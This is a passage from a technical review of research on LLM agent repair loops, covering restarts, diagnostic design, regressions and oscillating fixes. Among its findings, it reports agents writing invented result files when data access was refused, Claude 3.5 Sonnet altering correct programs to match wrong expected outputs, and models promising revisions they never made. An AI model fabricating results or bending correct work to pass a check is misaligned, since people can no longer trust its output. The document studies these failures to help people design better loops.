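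The smaller models seem to copy too much of their failed programs. When the prompt included the previous program, 33–68% of retries were almost identical to it, compared with 2–14% under resampling. Longer prompts don't explain the loss, because adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt made no significant difference. The loss was smaller for models with better first attempts, including two from the DeepSeek-Coder family, probably because their failed programs were better starting points.

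These results favour resampling for small models on short programs. For larger models, repair is at least competitive, but Arimbur's comparison does not show that it is better or cheaper.

### Long agent runs

A fresh draft of a HumanEval program takes a few hundred tokens. A coding agent working on a real repository may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring it before editing anything, and a restart repeats that exploration.

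Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied 147,002 recorded runs by agents built on open-weight models. They simulated restarts by stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same task. The two runs shared one token budget. They used a small statistical model to select which runs to stop, based on the task description and the agent's actions so far. The table shows the results for a budget of 75,000 tokens when the half of the active runs that looked least promising were restarted.

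| Agent framework and model | Solved without restarts | Solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 122B | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 122B | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

In 216 of 224 comparisons across all budgets and stopping thresholds, continuing the first run either solved more tasks than restarting at no greater cost or solved as many at lower cost. Seven of the other eight were exact ties. Restarting did worse because the second run had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the repository again.

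The early part of a run also revealed little about whether that attempt would succeed. The statistical model could partly identify hard tasks, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A 0.6-billion-parameter language model trained for the job did no better. Most repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome, which limits what restarting can achieve.

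These results concern restarts before the agent has finished. In a generate-validate-fix loop, a restart is easier to justify because the validator has already rejected the current artifact, but restarting still discards whatever the agent has learned about the repository.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found that well-timed restarts can help. They took 47 failed runs by an agent using Qwen3.6 27B and resumed each from many intermediate steps, about 331 times per run, to measure how its chance of success changed. They counted a restart as worthwhile when a new run with the remaining budget was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They found such a point in 30 of the runs, on average after seven steps. When they restarted the agent there, 39% of the new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated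 26% for continuing.

In the offline analysis, restarting at the measured points raised expected success from 44% to 57%, assuming that the method never interrupted a run that was going to succeed. Measuring those points is impractical, however, because timing one restart takes hundreds of trial runs. The methods that needed less computation lowered expected success, by 7 percentage points when every run restarted at step 10 and by 3 to 8 when runs restarted where a stronger model saw the first mistake. The two GPT-6 judges found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, so restarting at those mistakes would have interrupted work that was going well.

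A restart can lose less if it keeps the earlier edits. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that clears the conversation but gives the new run the previous edits as an optional, unverified patch. At one setting, this raised the share of tasks solved by 3 to 4 points for three open-weight models and used 20.5–36.9% more tokens. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a direct comparison from the same work, with Qwen3.6 27B and a more sensitive alarm. Keeping the edits raised the share solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%.

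Agents also keep going when they should stop. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 82% of failed recoveries kept running without real progress. *Termination Lag* (2026), which examines agents that keep running after solving a task, cites evidence that later edits can destroy a correct fix. Running the validator after each substantial edit and saving any version that passes avoids this loss.

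### A stopping rule

The evidence supports a small default budget that the loop extends only while repairs are making progress:

```
for draft in 1, 2:
    artifact = model(task)                       # no earlier conversation
    for round in 0, 1, 2, ...:
        diagnostic = validate(artifact)
        save(artifact, diagnostic)
        if diagnostic is empty:
            return artifact                      # accepted
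        if token budget is spent:
            return hand_to_person(best saved artifact)
        if round > 0 and diagnostic is unchanged:
            break                                # stuck: start again
        if round >= 3 and no further check passed:
            break                                # no progress: start again
        artifact = model(task, artifact, diagnostic)
return hand_to_person(best saved artifact)
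```

The three guaranteed rounds are based on the studies by Arimbur and by Kiecker and colleagues. The extension allows for tasks like the translations in *More with Less*, where the ninth repair could still help. No study has tested this exact rule, and the progress condition is an inference from REx's use of partial test results. If the validator returns only pass or fail, the loop should stop after the third repair.

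With a small model and short artifacts, Verma's results suggest skipping repairs and using the budget for fresh drafts at a temperature above zero. On a long agent run, the second draft should start in a new conversation but keep access to the earlier edits. The loop should not restart such a run just because a monitor or another model flags it as going badly.

The risk of false acceptances is another reason to allow only a few repair rounds. To set the limit more precisely, a developer can record how many artifacts each round repairs and check a sample of the accepted ones by hand. The loop should stop before the first round that costs more than its correct repairs are worth.

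## What makes a diagnostic useful to the model?

A diagnostic is useful when it gives the model information that it needs for the repair and does not already have. When the validator rejects a value, that information is often a list of acceptable values. The format of the list, prose or JSON, matters much less. Some diagnostics do harm, mainly when they are vague or suggest a fix that the model cannot carry out.

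### Listing what would have passed

Ray and Goyal compared diagnostics on 50 short text adventures generated by the program TextWorld. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, which the game ran from the beginning. If a command was impossible at that point, the model received a diagnostic and tried again, up to four calls in all.

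In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw diagnostic, which counted commands from zero, was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." A second version gave the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest". A third also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, and a fourth put the same information into JSON fields with a fixed label for the type of failure. After the fourth version, the model examined the chest instead, then used a command from the list, "take spork from type 4 chest", and won the game.

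| What the diagnostic contained | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: games won | Llama 3.1 8B: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rejection message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Position, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in JSON | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Showing where the plan failed increased Qwen's wins by four and Llama's by one. Adding the alternatives increased them by another 18 and 20, respectively. First plans won only 6 to 11 games whichever diagnostic followed, so most of the difference came from repair. JSON had no clear advantage in games won, although it took slightly fewer calls (130 against 147 for Qwen).

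Allowing more calls did not make up for a poor diagnostic. On 15 of the games, neither model won more games with the raw message when the limit rose from four calls to eight. With the alternatives, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11. The alternatives also still worked better than the raw message when Qwen sampled its plans at temperature 0.3 instead of 0.

Few validators can provide a list like this one. A compiler, for example, cannot list every correct program. The commands available in a room also reveal what is in the room and what the game calls it, so part of the gain may come from these new facts rather than from a clearer account of the error. No diagnostic can help when the validator accepts a wrong artifact, as in the HumanEval check described earlier.

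### How much detail helps with compiler errors

A compiler can report all or only part of what it infers about a program. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) varied how much was reported about type errors, such as using a list where a number belongs. They wrote ten small programs in Shplait, a teaching language that infers most types itself, and made six broken versions of each program, with one type error per version. A coding agent tried to repair all 60 under four conditions. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made ten attempts on each broken program under each condition. A repair counted only if the program also passed its tests.

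| What the agent received about the type error | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the failed tests | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Also the place where the compiler noticed the conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Also the other expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

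More detail helped Qwen at every step. Haiku repaired nearly everything in any condition, until the researchers replaced all the names in the programs with two-letter codes. Detail then mattered again, and the two types without a location were worse than test results alone. (Because of a bug, that condition did sometimes include a location.)

Qwen's successful repairs almost always came on the first edit. The detail seems to have helped the model identify the cause at the start, but it seems to have helped little over several rounds.

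For some programs, the results were the opposite of the averages. One broken program used `cons`, which adds a single item to a list, where it needed `append`, which joins two lists. Given a location that pointed at `cons`, Qwen repaired the program in all ten runs. Given the full set of expressions, it succeeded in only two, perhaps because the extra material drew it away from the line that needed changing.

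Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, studied a different kind of diagnostic, the remark a compiler prints when it cannot apply an optimisation. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rewrite small loops, without changing the results, so that the compiler could vectorise them (process several array elements at once). The model had one pass at each loop, plus up to three attempts to fix syntax errors, so this was not a full repair loop. At temperature 0.8, remarks roughly tripled the success rate, from 0.80% to 2.68% with the Clang compiler and from 2.38% to 6.95% with Intel's, but the model still failed more than nine times out of ten.

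Precise remarks helped far more than Clang's standard ones, one of which reports only that the loop contains unsafe dependent memory operations. Deo and colleagues wrote replacements by hand. Their published example identifies the two conflicting memory accesses by line and column and suggests storing one value in a temporary variable. For loops with that kind of conflict, where the program reads a value and later overwrites it, success at temperature 0.2 was 45 percentage points higher than without remarks. For loops that write a value and then read it, the gain was 50 points at temperature 0.8 but zero at 0.2. For loops that write to the same place twice, it never exceeded 9 points. Because the example combines an explanation with a suggested fix, the experiment can't separate their effects.

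Vague remarks sometimes led the model to change what the program computed. This happened often with a Clang remark about a value passed from one loop iteration to the next. Deo and colleagues call such remarks actively harmful, but their success rates only partly support this. Success could hardly fall with that remark, because the model almost never succeeded without it, and it rose by 0 to 1.2 points. Two other Clang remarks lowered success by up to 3 points. The programs whose computation changed are a greater danger than the lower success rates, because an agent loop that checked only for vectorisation might have accepted some of them.

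### Which compiler errors get repaired

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested a standard repair loop with ordinary messages from the C compiler gcc. Sixteen models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, wrote C programs for 699 tasks in up to five rounds. The loop raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For the tasks that improved most, the researchers compared the errors that remained after the loop with those after a single attempt.

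| Error | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Undefined reference, such as a call to a missing function | 86.8% |
| Syntax error | 75.5% |
| No code in the reply | 66.5% |
| Code in the wrong programming language | 43.6% |
| Code mixed with explanation, without markers around it | 35.7% |

Kjellberg and colleagues attribute the order to how easily the model could turn a message into an action. An undefined-reference error names the missing function. But if the model has written Python, a C compiler reports a series of C syntax errors and never mentions Python. A simple check before compilation could report that the reply contains no C code.

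The percentages probably overstate the effect of the messages, because they come from the tasks where the loop helped most. Unlike the first prompt, the repair prompt also asked for the program in a marked code block, which may explain much of the largest gain, Qwen3 4B's rise from 18.0% to 97.4%. A program that compiles can also still be wrong. In the three tasks for which the researchers read the programs, the loop reduced the number of incorrect ones from 26 to 14 out of 48, but raised the number of fully correct ones only from 12 to 16.

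Much stronger agents show a similar contrast. *LH-Bench* (2026) analyses 96 runs in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI turned visual designs into code, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents recovered from more than 85% of syntax, type and build errors but from only 17% of ambiguous configuration problems. However, these are different kinds of error, and the configuration problems may also have been harder to fix.

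### When extra detail adds nothing

Not every study finds that richer diagnostics help. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, had six models translate questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases. When a query failed, a model normally turned the failure into hints based on the database's schema. For 1,917 queries that had needed correction, the researchers passed on the raw database error instead. The share of results that exactly matched the reference fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. They conclude that the gain comes from detecting the failure and trying again, and that sophisticated feedback adds little.

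This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ray and Goyal, because the prompts differed. In the database study, the correcting model received the whole schema under both conditions, so it already had the list of valid names. In the text games, a model given the raw message had to guess what the game would accept. Prokopiou and colleagues also didn't test a retry with no error text, so their result doesn't show that the content of a diagnostic is useless.

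Ray and Goyal cite another Cypher system as independent support. *CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) compared several ways of presenting an error, and plain prose did nearly as well as the most elaborate structured version with far fewer tokens. But the system composes that prose from the same detailed error record, so the result supports Ray and Goyal's finding that prose works as well as JSON and is weaker evidence for raw messages.

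*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested the most recent models, five from OpenAI ranging from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 168 scenarios in which a tool call fails. The error messages ranged from "Operation failed." to a stated cause with a correct next step. When the mistake was visible in the call itself, such as an amount in the wrong format or a missing field, no wording changed the recovery rate by more than four points. Wording mattered a great deal when the cause was outside the call, such as an expired user login.

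| Task and models | Plainer diagnostic | Richer diagnostic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | bare rejection | position, rejected command, alternatives | 28% → 72% |
| Type errors, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | conflicting types | all expressions involved | 41.7% → 52.8% |
| Type errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 | conflicting types | all expressions involved | 93.3% → 95.7% |
| Database queries, six models | raw error | hints based on the schema | 19.9% → 20.9% |
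| Wrong format in a tool call, five OpenAI models | "Operation failed." | cause and correct next step | 83% → 82% |
| Expired login, the same five models | "Operation failed." | cause and correct next step | 61% → 84% |

The measures differ too much to compare the sizes of these gains, but the gains are large where the model lacked a fact or could not work it out, and small where the fact was already in its context. In the room-booking example, the prompt probably contains the schema, so a diagnostic that repeats the three room names adds little for a capable model. The capacities and the calendar are not in the prompt, so they belong in the diagnostic.

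There is little evidence on schema errors specifically. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) directly tested field-by-field JSON Schema diagnostics, but used a model with only half a billion parameters, which solved no task under any condition.

### Suggested fixes can backfire

A suggested fix helps only if the model can carry it out. In Xu and Wu's expired-login scenarios, the agents had a login tool and had used the credentials earlier in the conversation. When the error message gave only the cause of the failure, they recovered in 82% of trials. When it also suggested a terminal command, which they could not run, recovery fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5's fell only from 76% to 58%. Most of the agents that failed simply stopped, and Astra usually left the repair to the user. When the message named the login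 tool instead of the command, average recovery was 84%.

When the error was a rate limit, agents that read "Wait before retrying." recovered in 6% of trials, because they ended their turn without calling the tool again. A message that named the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%. Agents that read the uninformative "Operation failed." recovered in 59% of trials, since many of them retried, which always worked in this test.

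Such messages are common. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those suggestions depended on information about the caller that the server could not access. Developers who cannot change a server's messages can filter them. In the expired-login scenarios, GPT-6 Luna removed the suggestions when given a short prompt, which brought recovery back to 82%.

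A suggestion can also be feasible but wrong. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting*, adapted bug fixes from one codebase to a related one, for example from the text editor Vim to its offshoot Neovim. The two often use different names for the same function. When gcc finds an unknown name, it may suggest a similar one. Following those suggestions fixed 9 of 106 missing names in Neovim and 1 of 62 in older versions of the Linux kernel. Llama 3.1 70B, given the compiler's diagnostics, fixed 55 in Neovim and 21 in Linux. When it was also given pairs of functions showing how each codebase did the same job, it fixed 98 and 50. The compiler reported the errors correctly but lacked the information needed to repair them.

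Wrong information in a diagnostic can do more damage than missing information. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed correct programs to match wrong expected outputs. A validator can reduce this risk by applying its suggested fix to a copy of the artifact and offering the fix only if the copy passes.

### Where the diagnostic appears

The effect of a diagnostic can depend on where its text appears in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models three kinds of tool error. After a temporary fault, the model should repeat the call; after a fixable error, it should change the call; and after an access refusal, it should stop and tell the user.

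Tool errors usually reach the model inside the tool's result. When errors appeared there, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. The same five almost always took the right action when a note in the user's turn restated the error and replaced the failed call. However, removing the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after a permanent error in 95% of cases with the original conversation, but in only 2% when the failed call was removed. It correctly stopped in 100% of cases when the failed call was kept and the note was added in a new user message. That arrangement did best on average, though not for every model.

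The note also contained a sentence about what to do, which could prevent the model from inventing results, a worse failure than a wasted call. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, Qwen3-8B wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs and Qwen3-32B did so in 50%.

For a repair loop, Woo and colleagues' results favour putting the diagnostic in a new user message and keeping the rejected artifact in context. The small models Verma tested wrote better programs when the failed one was left out of their context, so this advice is safer for larger models and for single tool calls than for small models writing code. Moving tool output into a user message also gives it more authority, which a malicious tool could exploit.

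### The parts of a diagnostic

The second room booking put 12 people in Birch, which seats 8. A poor diagnostic for it would be:

```
Booking rejected: invalid room.
```

This is misleading as well as short, because Birch is a valid room name. A better version separates the parts:

```json
{
  "code": "ROOM_TOO_SMALL",
  "path": "/room",
  "observed": "Birch (8 seats)",
  "rule": "The room must have a seat for every attendee (12).",
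  "alternatives": ["Cedar (14 seats)", "Oak (30 seats)"],
  "fix": "Choose another room. Keep the number of attendees."
}
```

The diagnostic's code is mainly for the software around the model. Because the code stays the same when someone rewords the message, the software can use it to count errors or detect that two rounds failed for the same reason. The path and the observed value locate the problem. They helped little on their own in Ray and Goyal's games, but the model needs them when an artifact has dozens of fields.

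Stating the broken rule explains the rejection, and listing alternatives saves the model from guessing. The validator should list only rooms that would pass every other check. If Cedar were taken at that time, listing it would waste a repair round. An empty list is also useful, because it means the loop should ask a person instead of trying again. A failed test has no list of alternatives, so the best substitute is the input, the expected result and the actual result.

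The last field rules out a bad repair. The rule involves two values, so the model could also satisfy it by reducing the number of attendees to 8. The user specified the number of attendees, so the diagnostic should mark it as a value the model must not change.

The developer can keep this record for the logs and send the model the same facts as a sentence: "Birch seats 8, but 12 people are coming; choose Cedar or Oak and keep the number of attendees." Neither form guarantees a repair, since models sometimes ignore correct feedback, and neither shows that the booking is for the wrong Tuesday. The validator looked up which rooms were free on 15 December, so Cedar and Oak may not be free on the correct date.

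### Existing formats

Many validators already produce some of these parts. The 2020-12 version of JSON Schema defines four output formats. The "flag" format contains only whether the data passed, and "basic" adds a flat list of errors. "Detailed" arranges the errors in a tree that follows the schema, and "verbose" includes the result for every part of the schema, passed or failed. In the basic format, the error in the first room booking would look roughly like this:

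```json
{
  "valid": false,
  "errors": [{
    "instanceLocation": "/attendees",
    "keywordLocation": "/properties/attendees/type",
    "error": "'twelve' is not an integer"
  }]
}
```

The standard leaves the wording of `error` to each validator, so its quality varies. The two locations are more dependable. Code can use the first to look up the observed value in the artifact and the second to look up the rule in the schema. An `enum` rule also lists the allowed values.

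The Rust compiler prints its diagnostics as JSON when run with `--error-format=json`. Each diagnostic has a message, the source locations involved and a stable code, such as E0308 for mismatched types. When the compiler can propose a change, it adds the replacement text and a rating of how far to trust the change. `MachineApplicable` means a program may apply the change automatically, and `MaybeIncorrect` means the change may not be what the programmer wanted.

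| Part | JSON Schema, basic format | Rust compiler, JSON format |
|---|---|---|
| Stable code | last part of `keywordLocation`, such as `type` | `code` |
| Path | `instanceLocation` | file, line and column in `spans` |
| Observed value | look it up in the artifact | source text in `spans` |
| Rule broken | look it up in the schema | `message`, with a longer explanation under `code` |
| Alternatives | look them up in the schema, if it lists any | sometimes in the attached notes |
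| Suggested fix | none | `suggested_replacement`, with a rating |

The rating deals with part of the problem that Xu and Wu and Pan and colleagues found. A loop can apply the safest changes without calling the model, and label the others as uncertain or leave them out.

Diagnostics formatted for people may need to be converted for a model. The normal text output of gcc marks an error with symbols under the source line, which are easy to see on a screen but may confuse a model that reads a sequence of tokens. Pan and colleagues had gcc produce JSON instead and used it to build a plain description with the faulty line, the faulty token and the message. Tomczak gives each type of error its own fields. Syntax errors include the line, the column and an excerpt of the query; unknown-name errors include similar names and the valid ones; and type errors include the declared and observed types.

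### Many errors from one cause

One mistake can produce a long list of errors. If a C program calls a function that doesn't exist, an older compiler may assume it returns an integer and report further errors wherever the program uses the result as something else. A model that tries to fix every error may edit code that was correct.

Pan and colleagues therefore fix unknown names first, discard the other errors and compile again. The model receives all the remaining errors together only when there are no unknown names left. Tomczak's validator puts syntax errors first and skips some later checks if it finds one, because those checks are unreliable on a query that can't be parsed.

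Reporting only the first error would be simpler, but it uses up repair rounds. An artifact with five unrelated errors would need five rounds even if the model fixed each one at the first try, so it could never pass with a limit of three. A reasonable compromise is to report independent errors together and hold back those that probably follow from another error.

### A location that is not the cause

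A compiler reports the place where it detected a contradiction, which may be far from the mistake. In 21 of Krishnamurthi and Flatt's 60 programs, the compiler reported a different line from the one with the deliberate error, in one case 44 lines away. Krishnamurthi and Flatt saw no connection between this distance and the repair rate, though they did not test for one formally.

In a typical case from the Neovim patches, a function needed a pointer to a Boolean but received a pointer to an integer. The compiler flagged the function call, but the right repair was to change the variable's declaration on the line above. A loop that lets the model edit only the flagged line prevents this repair, so Pan and colleagues ask for a new version of the whole function. Krishnamurthi and Flatt warned the agent in their prompt that the bug might be elsewhere. A diagnostic can help by giving both sides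 of the mismatch, such as the type the function requires and the line that declared the variable.

### A schema with several branches

JSON Schema's `oneOf` keyword requires the data to match exactly one of several schemas. Suppose the booking system also accepts cancellations:

```json
{
  "oneOf": [
    { "properties": { "action": { "const": "book" },
                      "attendees": { "type": "integer" } },
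      "required": ["action", "attendees"] },
    { "properties": { "action": { "const": "cancel" },
                      "booking_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["action", "booking_id"] }
  ]
}
```

If the model writes `{"action": "book", "attendees": "twelve"}`, neither branch matches, and a typical validator reports the failures of both:

```
book branch:    attendees must be an integer
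cancel branch:  action must be "cancel"
cancel branch:  booking_id is missing
```

Only the first error matters, since the artifact is clearly meant to be a booking, but the list doesn't distinguish that error from the other two. The model could also produce a valid artifact by changing the action to "cancel" and inventing a booking ID. With ten branches, the list might contain thirty errors, only one of them useful.

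The remedy is to let one field decide which branch applies. The validator reads `action`, checks the artifact against only the matching branch and returns any errors. If `action` is missing or unknown, the diagnostic lists only the permitted actions. A developer can write this into the schema with if-then rules or select the branch in code before validation.

`oneOf` also fails when the data matches two branches. The matching branches produce no errors, so the diagnostic has to name them and the field that would distinguish them. If no such field exists, the fault is in the schema, and the model can't reliably fix the failure by editing the data.

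## Why do repairs fail or break something else?

Repairs often fail because the model does not act on a correct diagnostic. They break something else when the model rewrites parts of the artifact that were already correct. A model may also describe a repair it never made. Better diagnostics reduce these problems but don't eliminate them, so the loop needs its own safeguards.

### Correct feedback that models don't use

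Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, gave models almost ideal feedback and measured how much of it they used. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the explanations in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

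The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate science questions (GPQA), general exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), trivia and five-digit multiplication. For each task, the researchers estimated a target accuracy, which a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback.

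All the models made most of their improvement in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target. Even the best ones ended 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to seven problems. No model got more than 20% right on an invented form of multiplication that applied base-16 rules to ordinary numbers.

The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. The table shows the share of these errors that o4-mini attributed to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. o4-mini attributed most of the others to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

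| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, which may be too strong a word for some of the errors. A filter masked the answer in the feedback, so a model could accept an explanation and still be unable to finish the problem. Masking doesn't explain the failures on multiple-choice questions, where models often returned to the same one or two options round after round. Crossing off each rejected option would have led to the right one within the ten rounds.

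Several plausible causes of failed repairs made little difference. Neither problems that needed more reasoning steps nor questions about well-known subjects were noticeably harder to correct. Different models got stuck on different questions. Presenting the feedback as a conversation instead of a single prompt changed little. More than 95% of the time, the models said that they understood the feedback and would revise their views, so these assurances are almost useless for predicting whether a repair will follow.

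Measures of a model's confidence gave mixed results. The average probability that a model assigned to its tokens did not predict its final accuracy on multiplication. However, Jiang and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, did predict resistance to feedback. Feedback helped less when a model kept giving the same answer. Resampling is unlikely to help much in those cases either, because most new samples will repeat that answer.

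The researchers tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models, and both helped a little. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but added few correct ones. Adding a filter worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the target. The model generated 25 answers, code removed any the model had already tried, and the loop picked one of the rest at random.

This is a harder test than Ray and Goyal's text games, where the diagnostic could list valid commands, or the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, where comments could include the fix. The closest match in a repair loop is a failed test, which shows that a program is wrong but not what the right program looks like. Even so, explanations helped Llama 4 Maverick reach 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 percentage points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong.

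### Repairs that break a passing check

A regression is a check that passed before a repair and fails after it. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) looked for regressions in Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure such as storage, networks and access rights. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files for 458 tasks, under several prompts and temperatures. Terraform's validator checked the syntax of each version, and a scanner called Checkov checked its security. The loop sent the errors back to the model for up to five repair rounds.

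This produced 5,968 runs, with 4,440 repairs for which Checkov had results both before and after. Counting regressions was difficult because one check can apply to several resources in the same file. The researchers therefore counted in two ways:

| | Broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | the check passed for at least one resource | the check passed and failed for none |
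| After the repair | the check failed for at least one resource | the check failed and passed for none |
| Runs with a regression | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Repairs with a regression | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| Total regressions | 2,639 | 282 |

Agyekum and Santos defend the strict figure of 3.3% and call most of the other cases measurement artifacts. Some certainly are. The broad count includes a regression when one storage bucket passes the encryption check and another fails it, even if each bucket had the same result before the repair. But the strict count misses a real fault when both buckets were encrypted and the repair leaves one unencrypted. The true rate is probably between the two figures.

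Under the broad count, the first repair round had the most regressions (769), mainly because more runs were still active. The risk per repair was highest in the third round, at 29.5%, compared with 22.8% in the first and 20.8% in the fifth. Later repairs fixed 967 of the 2,639 regressions, usually in the next round. The other 63% remained when the run ended.

Most regressions came with a large rewrite. An automatic classifier, which nobody checked against human judgment, linked 79% of the repairs that caused regressions to restructuring, in which the model added, removed or replaced whole resources. Only 3.6% just deleted a security setting. Repairs that caused regressions changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. When the prompt included retrieved security guidance, Mistral changed a median of 32 lines per repair and had regressions in 33–41% of its runs, while Gemini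 changed 8 lines and had regressions in 2–5%. Under the strict count, neither model had any regressions in those runs.

One likely reason a repair breaks something else is that the model rewrites a whole block to fix one error and leaves out a setting that the diagnostic didn't mention. The diagnostic lists what failed but not what passed, so the model has no list of things to preserve.

### Why a check keeps changing its result

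Agyekum and Santos report oscillation, where a check alternates between passing and failing over successive rounds, in 28.5% of runs. The three checks that oscillated most all concern access permissions. One of them, CKV_AWS_356, oscillated in 925 runs. It rejects policies that use `*` to grant access to every resource when a narrower grant is possible.

In an invented example of this, the file has to pass both the access check and a second check that requires the program to write to a log.

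| Version | What the model writes | Access check | Logging check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | logging, with permission to write to `*` | fails | passes |
| 2 | no logging and no permission to write logs | passes | fails |
| 3 | logging again, with permission to write to `*` | fails | passes |

Each repair fixes the reported error by undoing the previous repair. A policy that named the one log the program needs would pass both checks. But each diagnostic contains only one of the two requirements, so it does little to direct the model toward a policy that meets both.

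When two diagnostics alternate, the usual rule of stopping when the same diagnostic appears twice in a row does not detect the repetition. The loop has to compare each result with all the earlier ones. Once an earlier failure returns, the next diagnostic should include both requirements and state that the model must meet them together.

The 28.5% figure is uncertain. A check that oscillates must go from passing to failing at least once, so every run with oscillation should also have a regression. But 1,698 runs reportedly had oscillation, and only 823 had a regression even under the broad count. Versions with invalid syntax, which Checkov could not check, may explain part of the difference. The regression count compares only consecutive versions that both have results, so it would miss a check that passed before an invalid version and failed after it.

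Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may restructure less. But repeated repair has also caused security problems outside Terraform. Agyekum and Santos cite earlier work on C and Java programs in which the number of vulnerabilities grew by 37.6% after five rounds.

### What happens when models "fix" correct code

Without a validator to end the loop, a model may keep editing a correct artifact. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked models to fix any bugs in C++ programs from programming competitions. The models saw only the current program, without tests, earlier versions or a description of the problem. The researchers ran hidden tests to determine which versions were correct.

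The experiment compared two ways of editing a program. The model either rewrote the whole file or fixed only the most important bug, by copying the faulty lines and writing their replacement. The table shows how often a single round changed the outcome at temperature 0. The damage rates come from runs that started with a correct program, and the repair rates from runs that started with an incorrect one.

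| Model and type of edit | Correct version made wrong | Wrong version made correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one small edit | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one small edit | 42.4% | 0.4% |

Both models did more damage than repair, especially with small edits. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and ran up to 100 rounds, the damage rate per round fell to about 1.5% for whole-file edits but was still around 20% for small edits.

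These models were small and didn't have the problem description. A program can be correct for one problem and wrong for another, so they often had to guess what the code should do. The results are a reason to be cautious about open-ended requests to find bugs, but they don't measure how often a coding agent with tests would break a program.

Some runs never settled. In one, Gemini changed the same line back and forth:

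```
round 1:   q *= l - k + 1;   →   q *= l - k;
round 2:   q *= l - k;       →   q *= l - k + 1;
```

The model judged each version to be wrong on a fresh reading. At temperature 0, the same program always produces the same edit, so this cycle would continue forever. The first edit also contradicted the model's explanation for it, which gave the correct length as `l - k + 1`, the value already in the code.

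Cycles were longer and more common with small edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent, while a small edit may need a second edit elsewhere to match it. They also suspect that a model may have one preferred way to write a program and treat other correct ways as faulty.

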